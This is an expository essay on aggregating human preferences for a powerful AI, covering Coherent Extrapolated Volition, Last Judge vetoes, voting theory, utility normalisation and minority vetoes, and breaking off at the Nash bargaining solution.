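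Leaving people alone works well for pizza, because one person's topping doesn't harm anyone else, but it works badly when one group wants to hurt another. If the islanders can't agree on whether to stop a gang that beats up strangers, an AI that stays out of it lets the beatings continue. For small conflicts, the Arbital article suggests a sensible alternative to doing nothing. If two people want juice and you can bring only one kind, you look for a kind that both like. If there isn't one, you pick something that one likes and the other doesn't much mind, and perhaps flip a coin to decide whose preference wins.

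Shutting down also has risks. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, argues that the extrapolation will probably fail to converge, because a prediction gives a range of possible futures and there may be no single collective wish that holds across all of them. He then asks how a project that stops itself would prevent other people from building a very powerful AI by different means. If a less scrupulous team is close behind, shutting down safely may only let that team build one first.

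### Why Yudkowsky demoted the rules

Yudkowsky admits confusing two purposes when he first wrote the essay. One was to design the "initial dynamic", the process that starts by finding out what humanity wants. The other was to describe a "Nice Place to Live", a world that CEV might run well for people who wanted to live in it. He decided that the rules about coherence and influence mainly suited the second purpose, and that they could appear in the initial dynamic only if they didn't make it too hard to improve.

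He had general reasons for keeping extra rules out of the starting design. Such rules complicate it, they are guesses, and a good initial dynamic should be able to work out any rules people need. Extra rules are also easier to add later than to remove.

If the coherence rules required very wide agreement to change the system, humanity might never get far from the programmers' first attempt. Yudkowsky accepted compromise over ordinary rules, but not over the rules for making rules, because a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to abolish if people must compromise on how to abolish it. So he wanted any side that won strongly enough to be able to rewrite everything.

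Requiring near-unanimity for repairs can harm even a minority. Suppose the programmers make a mistake that harms Fred's village and benefits everyone else. The people who benefit could then block the repair. Vetoes protect the people who do well under the existing rules, and they may not be the minority.

But the original rules would have given a determined minority some power to resist before anyone rewrote the system. After their demotion, a minority gets similar protection only if the majority later chooses to add it.

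### The 80% and the 20%

Yudkowsky's case of a selfish 80% and a fair-minded 20% shows how badly this could go. The 80% would not vote for a world that was terrible for themselves, but they might let anyone with enough computing power do anything with it, even create innocent beings and torture them, since this would not harm the majority. They might also rewrite the initial dynamic to include only themselves, or end the disagreement by making sure that the 20% grew up to be selfish as well.

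Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility. How easily it could happen depends on whether the coherence rules apply. In the same formula, suppose everyone's wishes are perfectly clear and the minority's opposition has the maximum strength of 10, giving it a weight of 200. Suppose also that support for a plan must have twice the weight of the opposition if the coherence rules apply, but otherwise only has to outweigh it.

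| Strength of the 80%'s wish | Weight | Without the coherence rules | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | fails | fails |
| 4 | 320 | passes | fails |
| 6 | 480 | passes | passes |

A nearly indifferent majority would lose if wishes were weighed by strength, or under a parliamentary model, where delegates for different values bargain with shares of influence. In Yudkowsky's torture example, the vote passes because most voters have nothing to lose, which sounds more like counting votes than weighing the strength of people's wishes. Weighing by strength would not protect the minority in the Arbital version, which supposes that 90% of people would gain so much from ruling as gods over artificial slaves that they would prevail even under the parliamentary model.

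One response is to give more weight to wise and kind people. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes this idea because it seems close to disenfranchisement. Someone would also have to decide who is wise. If the majority decides, the minority is no safer than before, and if the programmers decide, they are taking over the world by proxy. He would rather extrapolate everyone towards the people they wish they were. He hopes this would make humankind kinder, and says he would be ashamed to have meddled if the process would have worked without his interference.

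### Rovner's objection

A questioner, Christian Rovner, told Yudkowsky that the 80–20 case made him very uncomfortable. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner believed some things were wrong whatever anyone thought, while CEV put those things to a vote. But he added that an AI could learn about an inalienable right only from people who believed in it. If most of extrapolated humanity did not believe in the right, the majority might win.

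Rovner asked how that followed. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share that idea. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner answered. He wanted each person to have authority over their own life, and did not think this imposed anything on anyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that this would still mean choosing libertarianism for the whole of humanity. An AI could instead start from individual volitions, giving each person what that person would want and letting people influence each other only by consent. But the programmers would then have to decide what counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. Nobody could correct those decisions later, because a process that consults people only one at a time cannot redesign itself as a whole. People could use a collective process to switch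 to an individual one, but not the reverse. If only the reverse switch were possible, he would have started with individuals.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a system that allows coercion, even taking this argument into account. He had once been a libertarian who wanted to rule out even the smallest contact without consent, but he was no longer sure of that view.

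His argument about reversibility is good but incomplete, because a collective process can also make irreversible choices. If the 80% rewrite the system to exclude the 20%, the excluded people can't vote themselves back in. Starting with a collective process keeps options open only if the majority wants to keep them open, and in the 80–20 case it may not.

Rovner's alternative, a right to run one's own life, would protect the 20% from disenfranchisement, but it would protect the artificial beings whom the others want to torture only if those beings also counted as individuals. Yudkowsky is right that someone must decide who counts.

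Yudkowsky objects to a bill of rights on similar grounds. If he wrote down ten rights, he says, he would get at least three wrong. If we take this to mean that each right has an independent 70% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 3%. He guesses that the system's successor will have a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds humanity for ever, but he doesn't trust himself to write it.

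However, a bill of rights can be useful without being perfect. A single rule against removing anyone's vote would have addressed the most alarming part of the 80–20 case, though it might also have been wrong in a way nobody has thought of. The disagreement is over whether it is worse to include a rule that people later regret and find hard to remove, or to omit one that a minority needed on the first day. Yudkowsky worries more about including a bad rule, and says that writing in a bill of rights would be taking over the world. But leaving one out is also a choice by the programmers, and it favours majorities.

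### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky's main safeguard against a horrible result is an off switch. The programmers could appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Yudkowsky isn't certain that the system would need a Last Judge, and says that a better theory of how to build safe AI should settle the matter.

Yudkowsky would let the judge shut the process down but not edit the result. He argues that anyone may refuse to take part in something, whereas changing the outcome to suit oneself is taking over the world.

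This distinction gets weaker if the programmers can refuse a result and try again. After one refusal they might extrapolate an idealised generic human, and after another an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. If they can reject any number of results, they can eventually get the one they want. Yudkowsky therefore suggests a limit of about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since choosing one of three options takes about 1.6 yes-or-no questions. He says that programmers who take more than three tries are incompetent.

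The judge would find it hard to decide when to reject a future. Yudkowsky thinks that something about the future is guaranteed to horrify people today, however good it is, so shock alone is a poor reason to reject it. He imagines a judge who sees weeping parents and reads learned moral arguments for whatever has happened to their children. The Arbital article describes ancient Greeks who look at the output of their own CEV and reject it because nobody dies gloriously in battle. But if they refuse to look, a programming error might destroy them.

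The same article suggests keeping the programmers from learning anything from a rejected outcome. For example, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if he or she rejects the outcome. This would stop information from getting out, but it would also give the judge a strong personal reason to approve.

The judge gives little protection to people whose losses are ordinary. The judge must approve or reject the whole future, and so can't approve the cure for every disease while rejecting the demolition of Fred's shrine. Unless the shrine matters enough to justify giving up everything else, the judge will approve that future. The 20% in Yudkowsky's case would fare better, because a tolerant judge would probably reject a future full of torture. But they would be relying on the conscience of a judge whom the programmers choose.

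An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, adds that the switch might fail, or that reckless people might remove it because they were sure their goal for the AI was correct. Even a sensible team might disable it if it kept stopping the launch and a dangerous rival was about to succeed. A related essay, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues that a safety measure of this kind can't make a bad goal good. A restart button on an AI built to maximise suffering might save everyone, but the goal would be just as bad. Similarly, if CEV allows a majority to abuse a minority, the Last Judge may prevent the abuse in a particular case without giving the minority any say in CEV itself.

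### The contributor check

The Arbital article proposes a more elaborate check against a selfish majority, which works as follows.

1. The AI works out everyone's CEV but does not act on it.
2. It separately works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. The result may only approve or reject everyone's CEV.
3. If it approves, the AI acts on everyone's CEV.
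4. If it rejects, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any decision-making process that would ignore both the wishes and the welfare of others if it had unchecked power. The contributors' CEV then approves or rejects this fallback.
5. If it rejects the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely and the contributors reconsider.

The AI would also remove some strategic thinking. It would delete the extrapolated people's worries about the check, so that the threat of rejection didn't shape their wishes. It would stop the contributors' CEV from rejecting a result merely because the fallback looked better, since the contributors are supposed to judge only whether everyone's CEV is too horrible to allow.

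The fallback is justified by a kind of poetic justice. If someone who would have ignored everyone else complains about being excluded, either acting without regard for others is acceptable, in which case the contributors may do it too, or it is wrong, in which case the complaint has no basis. The last step has a simpler defence, which is that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built.

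This protects the 20% much better than hoping for the best, provided that the contributors share the 20%'s values. If the contributors are as selfish as everyone else, they will approve the world of artificial slaves at the third step. A decent person who contributed nothing has no vote in the check, and a rich funder may have a large one. The check also needs its own aggregation rule, because the contributors may disagree.

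A reader commenting below the Arbital article also questions the equal weights in everyone's CEV. If the aim is to avoid a fight over AI, the reader asks, why not give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect? Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The contributor check returns some of that influence, but as a veto held by the people who built the machine.

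The contributors who cast this veto are also extrapolated, so their extrapolation could go wrong too. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* considers an off switch controlled by an extrapolated version of a man called Steve. In its example, the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so the procedure produces a being that comes from Steve's neurons but isn't really an improved Steve. This being knows what went wrong, but it lets a terrible plan go ahead because it feels that something non-human shouldn't veto a human project. Steve himself doesn't object because he hasn't noticed the flaw. The story is far-fetched, but the same worry applies to the contributor check. If the same faulty method extrapolates both humanity and the contributors, the contributors may approve the result because of the mistake they were supposed to catch.

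### What dissenters are left with

People whose wishes lose out under CEV don't have to agree that they were wrong, because Yudkowsky claims no moral authority for it. He does think it silly for people to argue with their own extrapolated volition, since they would be opposing conclusions they would have reached anyway. He wants a CEV that helps in an emergency and doesn't lecture people, so that they can work out their own philosophies and one day vote directly.

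This leaves dissenters free to think what they like but powerless to stop the result. Yudkowsky keeps more control for himself. He would refuse to help people get certain things even if they coherently wanted them, and he gives the programmers an inalienable right to halt the project before its final launch, a right Rovner does not have.

### Goertzel's alternative

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks the problems start with extrapolation. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he retells Yudkowsky's story about the murder of Steve as one about marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie because, he says, she is smart and sexy. The AI discovers that she reminds him of his mother, and that a more reflective Fred would be disgusted by the match. Goertzel suggests that most people would be extremely wary of an AI that overruled Fred on these grounds and told him this was what he really wanted.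 He adds that part of being Fred is finding out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way.

Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), starts from people's actual goals and beliefs. It combines these into a single set that is logically consistent, compact, well supported by evidence, and similar on average to the sets people already hold. The evidence requirement means CAV can still correct some mistakes, but Goertzel doesn't want factual accuracy to override people's preferences in every case. He expects CAV to inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. He suggests counting only the goals and beliefs people display in a reflective mood, not those they display in a rage.

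What happens to a minority depends on how CAV takes the average. Suppose 80 islanders want to use all of a common for grazing, and 20 want to plant all of it with trees. If the compromise plants a share *w* of the land, it lies at a distance *w* from the majority's wish and 1 − *w* from the minority's. One way to choose *w* is to minimise

80*w*ᵖ + 20(1 − *w*)ᵖ,

where a higher power *p* puts more emphasis on large disappointments. With *p* = 1, the best *w* is 0 and the tree-planters get nothing. With *p* = 2 they get a fifth of the land, and as *p* grows their share approaches half.

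Goertzel lists *p*, the power used in the average, among CAV's free parameters. He considers it a strength of CAV that people can see and argue about these choices, and suspects that CEV would have just as many if anyone wrote it out precisely. He is probably right about CEV, because its coherence rules contain many unstated weights. But if *p* is open to argument, the islanders could argue about it for as long as they would have argued about the land.

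Ed Porter, commenting on Goertzel's post, points out that CAV also needs to account for how much each goal matters to people. Many people think a minority's very important desire should sometimes outweigh a majority's less important one. Yudkowsky's coherence rules allowed for this, but CAV's four criteria don't mention it.

Goertzel later clarified that he meant a "conceptual blend" rather than a simple average. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, the blend he proposed in 2012 would bring different values and perspectives together harmoniously. A good blend might satisfy everyone about the common, perhaps with an orchard where animals can graze. Fred and his neighbours have a harder problem because they can't both keep the diamond in a shrine and trade it for medicine.

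## Can voting or adding up utilities settle the conflict fairly?

When no blend will satisfy everyone, a group can vote, or it can add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the option with the highest total. Both methods are common, but both can be unfair to the losers, even when everyone is fully informed and the group knows exactly what each person wants.

### Arrow's theorem

Before Fred, Gita and Hal talked about the diamond, their rankings formed a cycle in which majorities preferred the shrine to medicine, medicine to the boat, and the boat to the shrine. Suppose they still hold these rankings after long reflection, and they decide to vote on two of the options and then put the winner against the third.

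| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrine or medicine | Shrine | Shrine or boat | Boat |
| Medicine or boat | Medicine | Medicine or shrine | Shrine |
| Boat or shrine | Boat | Boat or medicine | Medicine |

Whoever sets the order of the votes can make any option win. Whichever option wins, two of the three neighbours would have preferred the same alternative.

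In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that this sort of trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He looked for a procedure that turns everyone's rankings into a ranking for the group, and he required it to meet some conditions that look modest. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives an answer for every combination of rankings that people might have.
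- Social ordering: the answer is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

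Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Pairwise majority voting fails only because it can produce cycles, and letting one person decide everything violates only the condition against dictatorship.

Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. Suppose the group can be indifferent between the shrine and the medicine, and between the medicine and the boat, but still prefer the shrine to the boat. Allan Gibbard showed that every procedure that meets the remaining conditions has a set of privileged people, who get their way when they agree and can each veto any group preference they oppose. If that set includes everyone, the group has no preference between any two options people disagree about.

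### What idealising can change

Arrow's theorem applies to idealised rankings just as it does to ordinary ones, so replacing people's actual preferences with idealised ones doesn't avoid the theorem if people can still hold any ranking after reflection. Reflection could help only if it ruled out enough combinations of rankings. For example, majority voting works well when an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, which deliberation sometimes encourages.

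Arrow demanded a rule that handles all 2,197 combinations because people choose a procedure before they know everyone's preferences. That reason also applies to something like CEV, even though an AI that had already extrapolated everyone would face just one combination. Its designers would have to write the rule before they saw the results. If they waited, they could pick whichever rule made their own side win.

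There are also impossibility theorems for a single combination of rankings, but they need a stronger condition called neutrality, which requires the group to treat two pairs of options alike whenever people's rankings of them follow the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with neutrality. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and we can give some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, their preferences would be the same, so neutrality would require the same verdict, even though we would be taking from the poor to give to the rich.

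Neutrality is therefore easy to reject, but doing so requires looking at more than rankings. The rankings in this example show that Peter loses, but not whether he loses a meal or a second sports car. Even extrapolating his wishes perfectly would not help if the procedure then kept only his ranking of the options.

### A majority that barely cares

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. A voting rule meets the Condorcet criterion if it always chooses a Condorcet winner when one exists. This seems a reasonable requirement for elections. Thomas Cederborg's essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers what would happen if a very powerful AI followed such a rule.

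Suppose 51% of people agree about everything, and they think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Hurting them then beats every alternative by 51 votes to 49, so any voting rule that meets the Condorcet criterion selects it, no matter how little the majority cares or how much the minority would suffer.

Cederborg points out that in ordinary politics a majority this indifferent would drop the idea, because persecuting nearly half the population risks civil war. An AI that could do it with no risk or other downside to the majority would remove that reason for restraint. He is right that the Condorcet criterion alone gives the minority no protection. His example requires a majority that agrees on everything and is slightly cruel after full reflection. That may be unlikely, but a rule for deciding humanity's future should be able to handle it.

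Adding chance doesn't necessarily help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voting theory applied to AI, describes a method called maximal lotteries. It gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average in majority comparisons. In the neighbours' cycle, each option would get a one-third chance, which seems fair. But in Cederborg's case, hurting the minority is the Condorcet winner, so it gets a probability of 100%.

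The Borda rule, which gives options points for their places in each person's ranking, can save the minority, but only by breaking Arrow's independence condition. If a majority of 51 voters prefers harm to peace and a minority of 49 prefers peace to harm, harm wins by 51 points to 49. Adding a third option, a bad harvest, reverses this result if the majority ranks it last and the minority ranks it between peace and harm. With two points for first place and one for second, peace beats harm by 149 points to 102, although no voter has changed their ranking of the two.

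| Options on the ballot | Harm | Peace | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and peace | 51 | 49 | – |
| Harm, peace and a bad harvest | 102 | 149 | 49 |
| Harm, peace and slightly different harm | 151 | 98 | 51 |

Peace wins once the bad harvest is on the ballot, because the minority can then show that it ranks harm below even a bad harvest. In the last row, the third option is instead a near-copy of harm, which everyone ranks just below the original, and harm wins again. Nobody has changed their mind about harm and peace, so the minority's safety depends on which other options happen to be on the ballot.

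### Adding up gains and losses

If we know how strongly people feel, the 51/49 case looks easy. Suppose each of the 51 would gain 1 unit of utility from the harm and each of the 49 would lose 100. The total is 51 − 4,900 = −4,849, so the AI should leave the minority alone. Unlike counting votes, adding utilities includes how much the minority would suffer.

Adding up utilities protects a minority from a nearly indifferent majority, but not from one large or keen enough that its total gain exceeds the minority's total loss. If each member of the majority gained 100 instead, the total would be 5,100 − 4,900 = 200, and the harm would go ahead. It would also go ahead if one person lost 100 and 101 people each gained 1.

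Adding utilities also requires comparing them between people, as it did with the diamond. If we measure the minority's losses in units 100 times larger, each of them loses only 1, and the total becomes 51 − 49 = 2, which now favours the harm.

Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he allowed procedures to use only rankings. The economist Amartya Sen later let people submit numbers showing how strongly they prefer one option to another. He found that this alone doesn't avoid an impossibility result like Arrow's, because the numbers also have to be comparable between people.

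People could instead grade each option on a shared scale of excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and we could rank the options by their median grades. This meets Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. But it does little for the 49%, because if 51 people grade the harm as excellent and 49 grade it as terrible, the median grade is excellent. People may also mean different things by the same grade. If their standards vary enough, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

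### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up utilities that starts from rather weak assumptions. The argument concerns preferences over gambles as well as definite outcomes. Suppose Fred is indifferent between getting medicine for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the shrine and a 90% chance of the boat. If we give the boat a utility of 0 and the shrine 10, medicine gets 1. Utilities worked out this way from choices between gambles are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

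Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes the following:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, they rank all gambles consistently, they don't change their preference between two gambles when we mix both with the same third one, and they treat no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another.
2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
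3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

We can therefore represent the group's preferences by a weighted sum of individual utilities, *W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. If we also assume that the group prefers whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive.

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities, but it doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. In the original table for the diamond, Fred gave the shrine 10 and medicine 1, while Gita and Hal each gave the shrine 4 and medicine 6. If Gita and Hal each have a weight of 1 and Fred has a weight of *w*, the shrine gets 10*w* + 8 and medicine gets *w* + 12, so the shrine wins if *w* is more than 4/9. A group that sets *w* at 1 therefore chooses the shrine and a group that sets it at 0.1 chooses medicine, though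 both satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions. Giving everyone a weight of 1, which sounds fair, means nothing until we have chosen a unit for each person's utility, and the theorem doesn't provide the common scale needed to do that.

According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), Sen also regarded the result as "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it shows how we can write down certain preferences, not that we should maximise total welfare. The economist John Weymark made this criticism formally precise. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) explains that the criticism rests on the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities only represent an ordering of gambles, while utilitarianism needs a measure of how much better off people are.

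Suppose Fred's welfare could be 0, 1 or 4 on some independent measure. He dislikes risk, and is indifferent between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or 4, so the utilities derived from his preferences between gambles are 0, 1 and 2. A plan that moves him from 1 to 4 raises his welfare by 3 but his utility by only 1. If the plan also lowers Gita's welfare and utility by 2 each, it raises total welfare by 1 but lowers total utility by 1. Choosing by total utility would therefore deny Fred the plan because he dislikes risk, although the plan involves none.

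A later paper, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own. If that is right, Fred's utilities may have no independent scale of 0, 1 and 4 to misrepresent. This seems a good reply to Sen's complaint about measuring one person's good, but it doesn't help us compare different people's good. Even if Fred's utilities are the best possible measure of his own good, someone still has to choose *w*.

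The assumption that the group should follow expected utility theory is also open to doubt. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that it leaves no room for fair chances. If there is one dose of medicine, and it is equally good for the group to give it to Gita's child or Hal's, the theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Gita's child. Hal could reasonably disagree, because even if his child loses the toss, the child had a chance of getting the medicine.

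### Giving everyone an equal say

Perhaps we can choose the units by a fair method, without discovering how people's feelings compare. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord discuss methods that set each person's scale using a statistical feature of that person's utilities. They focus on a similar problem, in which someone is unsure which of several moral theories is correct, but think their arguments are also relevant to combining people's preferences.

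A method for combining conflicting preferences could have different aims. It might be meant to capture how people's preferences really compare, or to give a fair compromise when there are no facts about how they compare. Or it might be designed to ignore any such facts so that a "utility monster", someone with enormously strong preferences, doesn't dominate everyone else.

A simple method is range normalisation, which gives each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. It ignores everything between the extremes, and this can distort people's influence. Suppose Fred prefers the shrine and Gita prefers medicine. With only these two options, each has a gap of 1 between them, so they tie. Someone then adds closing the school as a third option. Fred, who has no children, thinks this is just as bad as medicine, so his gap stays at 1. Gita places it 50 times as far below medicine as she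 places the shrine, so her gap between shrine and medicine shrinks to 0.02. It now takes 50 people like Gita to match one Fred, even though nobody wants to close the school.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour variance normalisation, which divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation so that everyone's utilities are equally spread out. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

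Their main argument for equalising the standard deviations of people's utilities is geometrical. Suppose we plot Fred's utilities for two options, one on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical. If he is indifferent, the point lies on the diagonal where the two are equal, and his preferences don't affect the choice. The further the point is from the diagonal, the more influence he has. With any number of options, his distance from indifference is proportional to the standard deviation of his utilities. Equalising the standard deviations therefore puts everyone equally far from having no influence, which is one way to define an equal say. This argument uses straight-line distance, and other measures of distance lead to other methods, including range normalisation.

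They also argue for variance normalisation by appealing to voting power. A small increase in a person's weight should improve the expected result, as that person judges it, by the same amount for everyone. If we measure the improvement on the same scale we use to make the decision, variance normalisation is the only method that achieves this.

### Bob and the billions

Variance normalisation gives a lot of power to people with narrow tastes. Cederborg imagines a man called Bob, who gives the highest possible utility to one option and the lowest to all the rest. He argues that if a powerful AI normalised everyone's utilities by variance and added them up, Bob would outvote billions of ordinary people.

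Suppose Bob gives one of *n* equally weighted options 1 and the others 0. His mean is 1/*n* and his variance is (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*), so dividing by the standard deviation turns his gap of 1 into *n*/√(*n* − 1), which is about √*n*. Gita gives half the options 1 and the other half 0. Her variance is ¼ and her standard deviation is ½, so her gap becomes 2.

If *m* people like Gita all dislike Bob's option and share an alternative they like, they outweigh him only if 2*m* is more than √*n*, so Bob wins once *n* is greater than about 4*m*². With 10,000 options, his gap is about 100, enough to balance 50 opponents. To beat eight billion people, he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, and 68 independent yes-or-no choices about how to arrange the world produce more than that.

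Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also describe two alternatives, MD and MADAM. MD equalises the average difference between two options, and MADAM equalises the average distance from the median option. Bob also wins under these, as Cederborg notes, and he does even better. The table shows the gaps with 10,000 options.

| Method | Bob's gap | Gita's gap | Opponents Bob can balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
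| Variance | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| MD | 5,000 | 2 | 2,500 |
| MADAM | 10,000 | 2 | 5,000 |

The result depends on how many options Bob's opponents find terrible. If they found only his option terrible and the rest fine, each of their gaps would be as large as his, and two of them would beat him. Cederborg replies that ordinary people don't have preferences like that, because if a world full of suffering is the worst possible for someone, countless slightly different worlds will be almost as bad. More generally, if Bob's opponents consider a share *q* of the options equally terrible and the rest equally good, he wins when *n* is greater than about *m*²/(*q*(1 − *q*)), so unless *q* is tiny, he wins once there are enough options.

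### Is the fault in how we count the options?

Bob's power seems to come partly from how the options are counted. Suppose the 10,000 options are one shrine and 9,999 ways of trading the diamond for medicine that differ only in bottle colour. Fred wants the shrine and doesn't care about bottle colour. His gap is 100. If we count all the medicine options as one, there are only two options and his gap falls to 2, the same as Gita's. Listing the bottle colours separately shouldn't give anyone 50 times as much influence.

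Cotton-Barratt and colleagues let options count unequally, weighting each by how probable the decision-maker thought it was before having any evidence. If Bob's favourite has a weight of *p*, his gap is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), however many variants we list. In a group, people will disagree about these probabilities, so someone has to choose one set for everyone. That choice can decide the result, because giving Bob's option a weight of 1 in 10,000 makes him 50 times as powerful as giving it a weight of one half.

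Merging similar options also requires a judgment about which differences matter. Fred thinks bottle colours are trivial, but a person whose religion forbids red glass does not. If we merge options only when everyone values them the same, Bob's favourite remains separate, because he values it differently from everything else. If we merge it with options that other people find similar, we ignore his preferences before we have counted them.

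So better counting would help, but the rule is also flawed. Whatever weights we choose, someone who cares only about a sufficiently improbable option will have an enormous gap. This may be reasonable when a group makes many decisions. Bob's favourite will usually be unavailable, and he will then have no influence because he is indifferent between the other options. A large say on the rare occasion when he does care makes up for this. But if the group makes only one decision, about how an AI will run the world from then on, and Bob's option is available, he gets the large say without first having gone without influence.

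Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to average over all the decisions someone might face, partly because setting the scale separately for each decision can lead to cycles. Averaging doesn't restrain Bob in Cederborg's case, because he cares about only one decision, the choice of a successor AI. This is awkward for a method meant partly to stop fanatical moral theories from dominating. Switching from range to variance normalisation reduces the influence of a strict theory that divides options into two large groups, permitted and forbidden, relative to a theory on which only a few options are extremely good or bad. But it also increases the influence of a person who wants only one thing.

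Switching methods may only replace one problem with another. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill on methods of this kind, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that they found none that was clearly best. He adds that any method that respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator will be vulnerable to lying and to changes in the list of options. An AI that could extrapolate people's preferences directly would not need to worry much about lies, but it would still need a list of options.

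### Giving minorities a veto

AI developers now face these problems in practice. They often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer and fitting a score that predicts their choices. When people disagree because their values differ, fitting the score aggregates their preferences, though it looks like measurement. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues therefore argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use voting theory to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it.

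Halpern and colleagues explain that, under idealised conditions, the standard method of fitting scores ranks answers in the same order as the Borda rule. As with that rule, adding near-copies of an answer can change the result. Many developers also reduce people's judgments on each pair to a simple majority verdict before fitting the scores. The method then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, so a narrow majority that agrees about everything always determines the ranking.

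Comparing pairs also doesn't show how much the losers lose. An even split may mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that two groups have strong opposing preferences. One comparison from each person can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough under certain assumptions about the structure of people's preferences.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose protecting minorities without measuring strength of feeling. They criticise the AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues tested because it chooses between draft statements with a voting rule that meets the Condorcet criterion. Suppose the system writes 99 neutral statements, which people see as equally good, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the rule selects it.

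Their alternative builds on the proportional veto core, introduced by Hervé Moulin in 1981, which gives each group power to block options in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share *s* of the voters can block an option if all its members prefer other options that together make up more than 1 − *s* of the list. In Cederborg's case, the 49% can block the option of being hurt as much as possible if they prefer more than 51% of the options to it, and they prefer all the others. Bob's vote blocks almost nothing, and the billions who hate his favourite option can easily block it.

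A simple procedure finds an option that no group can block. The voters take turns in a random order, and each removes an equal share of the list, starting with the remaining option they like least. Together they remove slightly less than the whole list, so at least one option always remains.

*k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes the proportional veto core as the best possible guarantee against a minority's worst outcomes, and studies a range of rules that trade this protection off against the majority's wishes. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version in which a minority's blocking power depends on how many people approve of the option it wants to block. This seems sensible when a few people try to stop a popular road, but it could be worrying in Cederborg's case, where 51% approve of the persecution.

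A group's vetoes are also limited. A minority of 10%, acting alone, can block only about the worst 10% of the options, so if 30% of the list would hurt its members, about two-thirds of those harmful options remain. The choice of list therefore matters as much here as it did with variance normalisation. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the distribution of options a yardstick for each group's influence and saying that voters must find it broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other things, asking a language model to write statements from the point of view of randomly chosen voters. Few of the options would then come from a small minority's point of view, and a majority that wanted to hurt that minority could fill much of the list with ways of doing so.

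Even with a well-chosen list of options, people can use a veto to block what they most fear, but not to get what they most want. The tree-planters on Goertzel's common might gladly give up their say about the temple for a fifth of the land, but a veto gives them no way to make that trade.

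## Can bargaining protect a minority?

The tree-planters would do better if they could bargain. Bargaining theory studies how people with different aims can agree on an outcome that each prefers to no agreement. Bargaining lets a minority trade what it cares about less for what it cares about more. However, what the minority can get depends on what would happen without a deal, and people who want to hurt others can exploit this.

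### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), gave what became the standard account of which deal two parties should reach. Each possible deal gives them utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂. If they fail to agree, they get *d*₁ and *d*₂ instead, which is called the disagreement point. Among the deals that leave neither party worse off than disagreement, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

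(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂),

the product of their gains.

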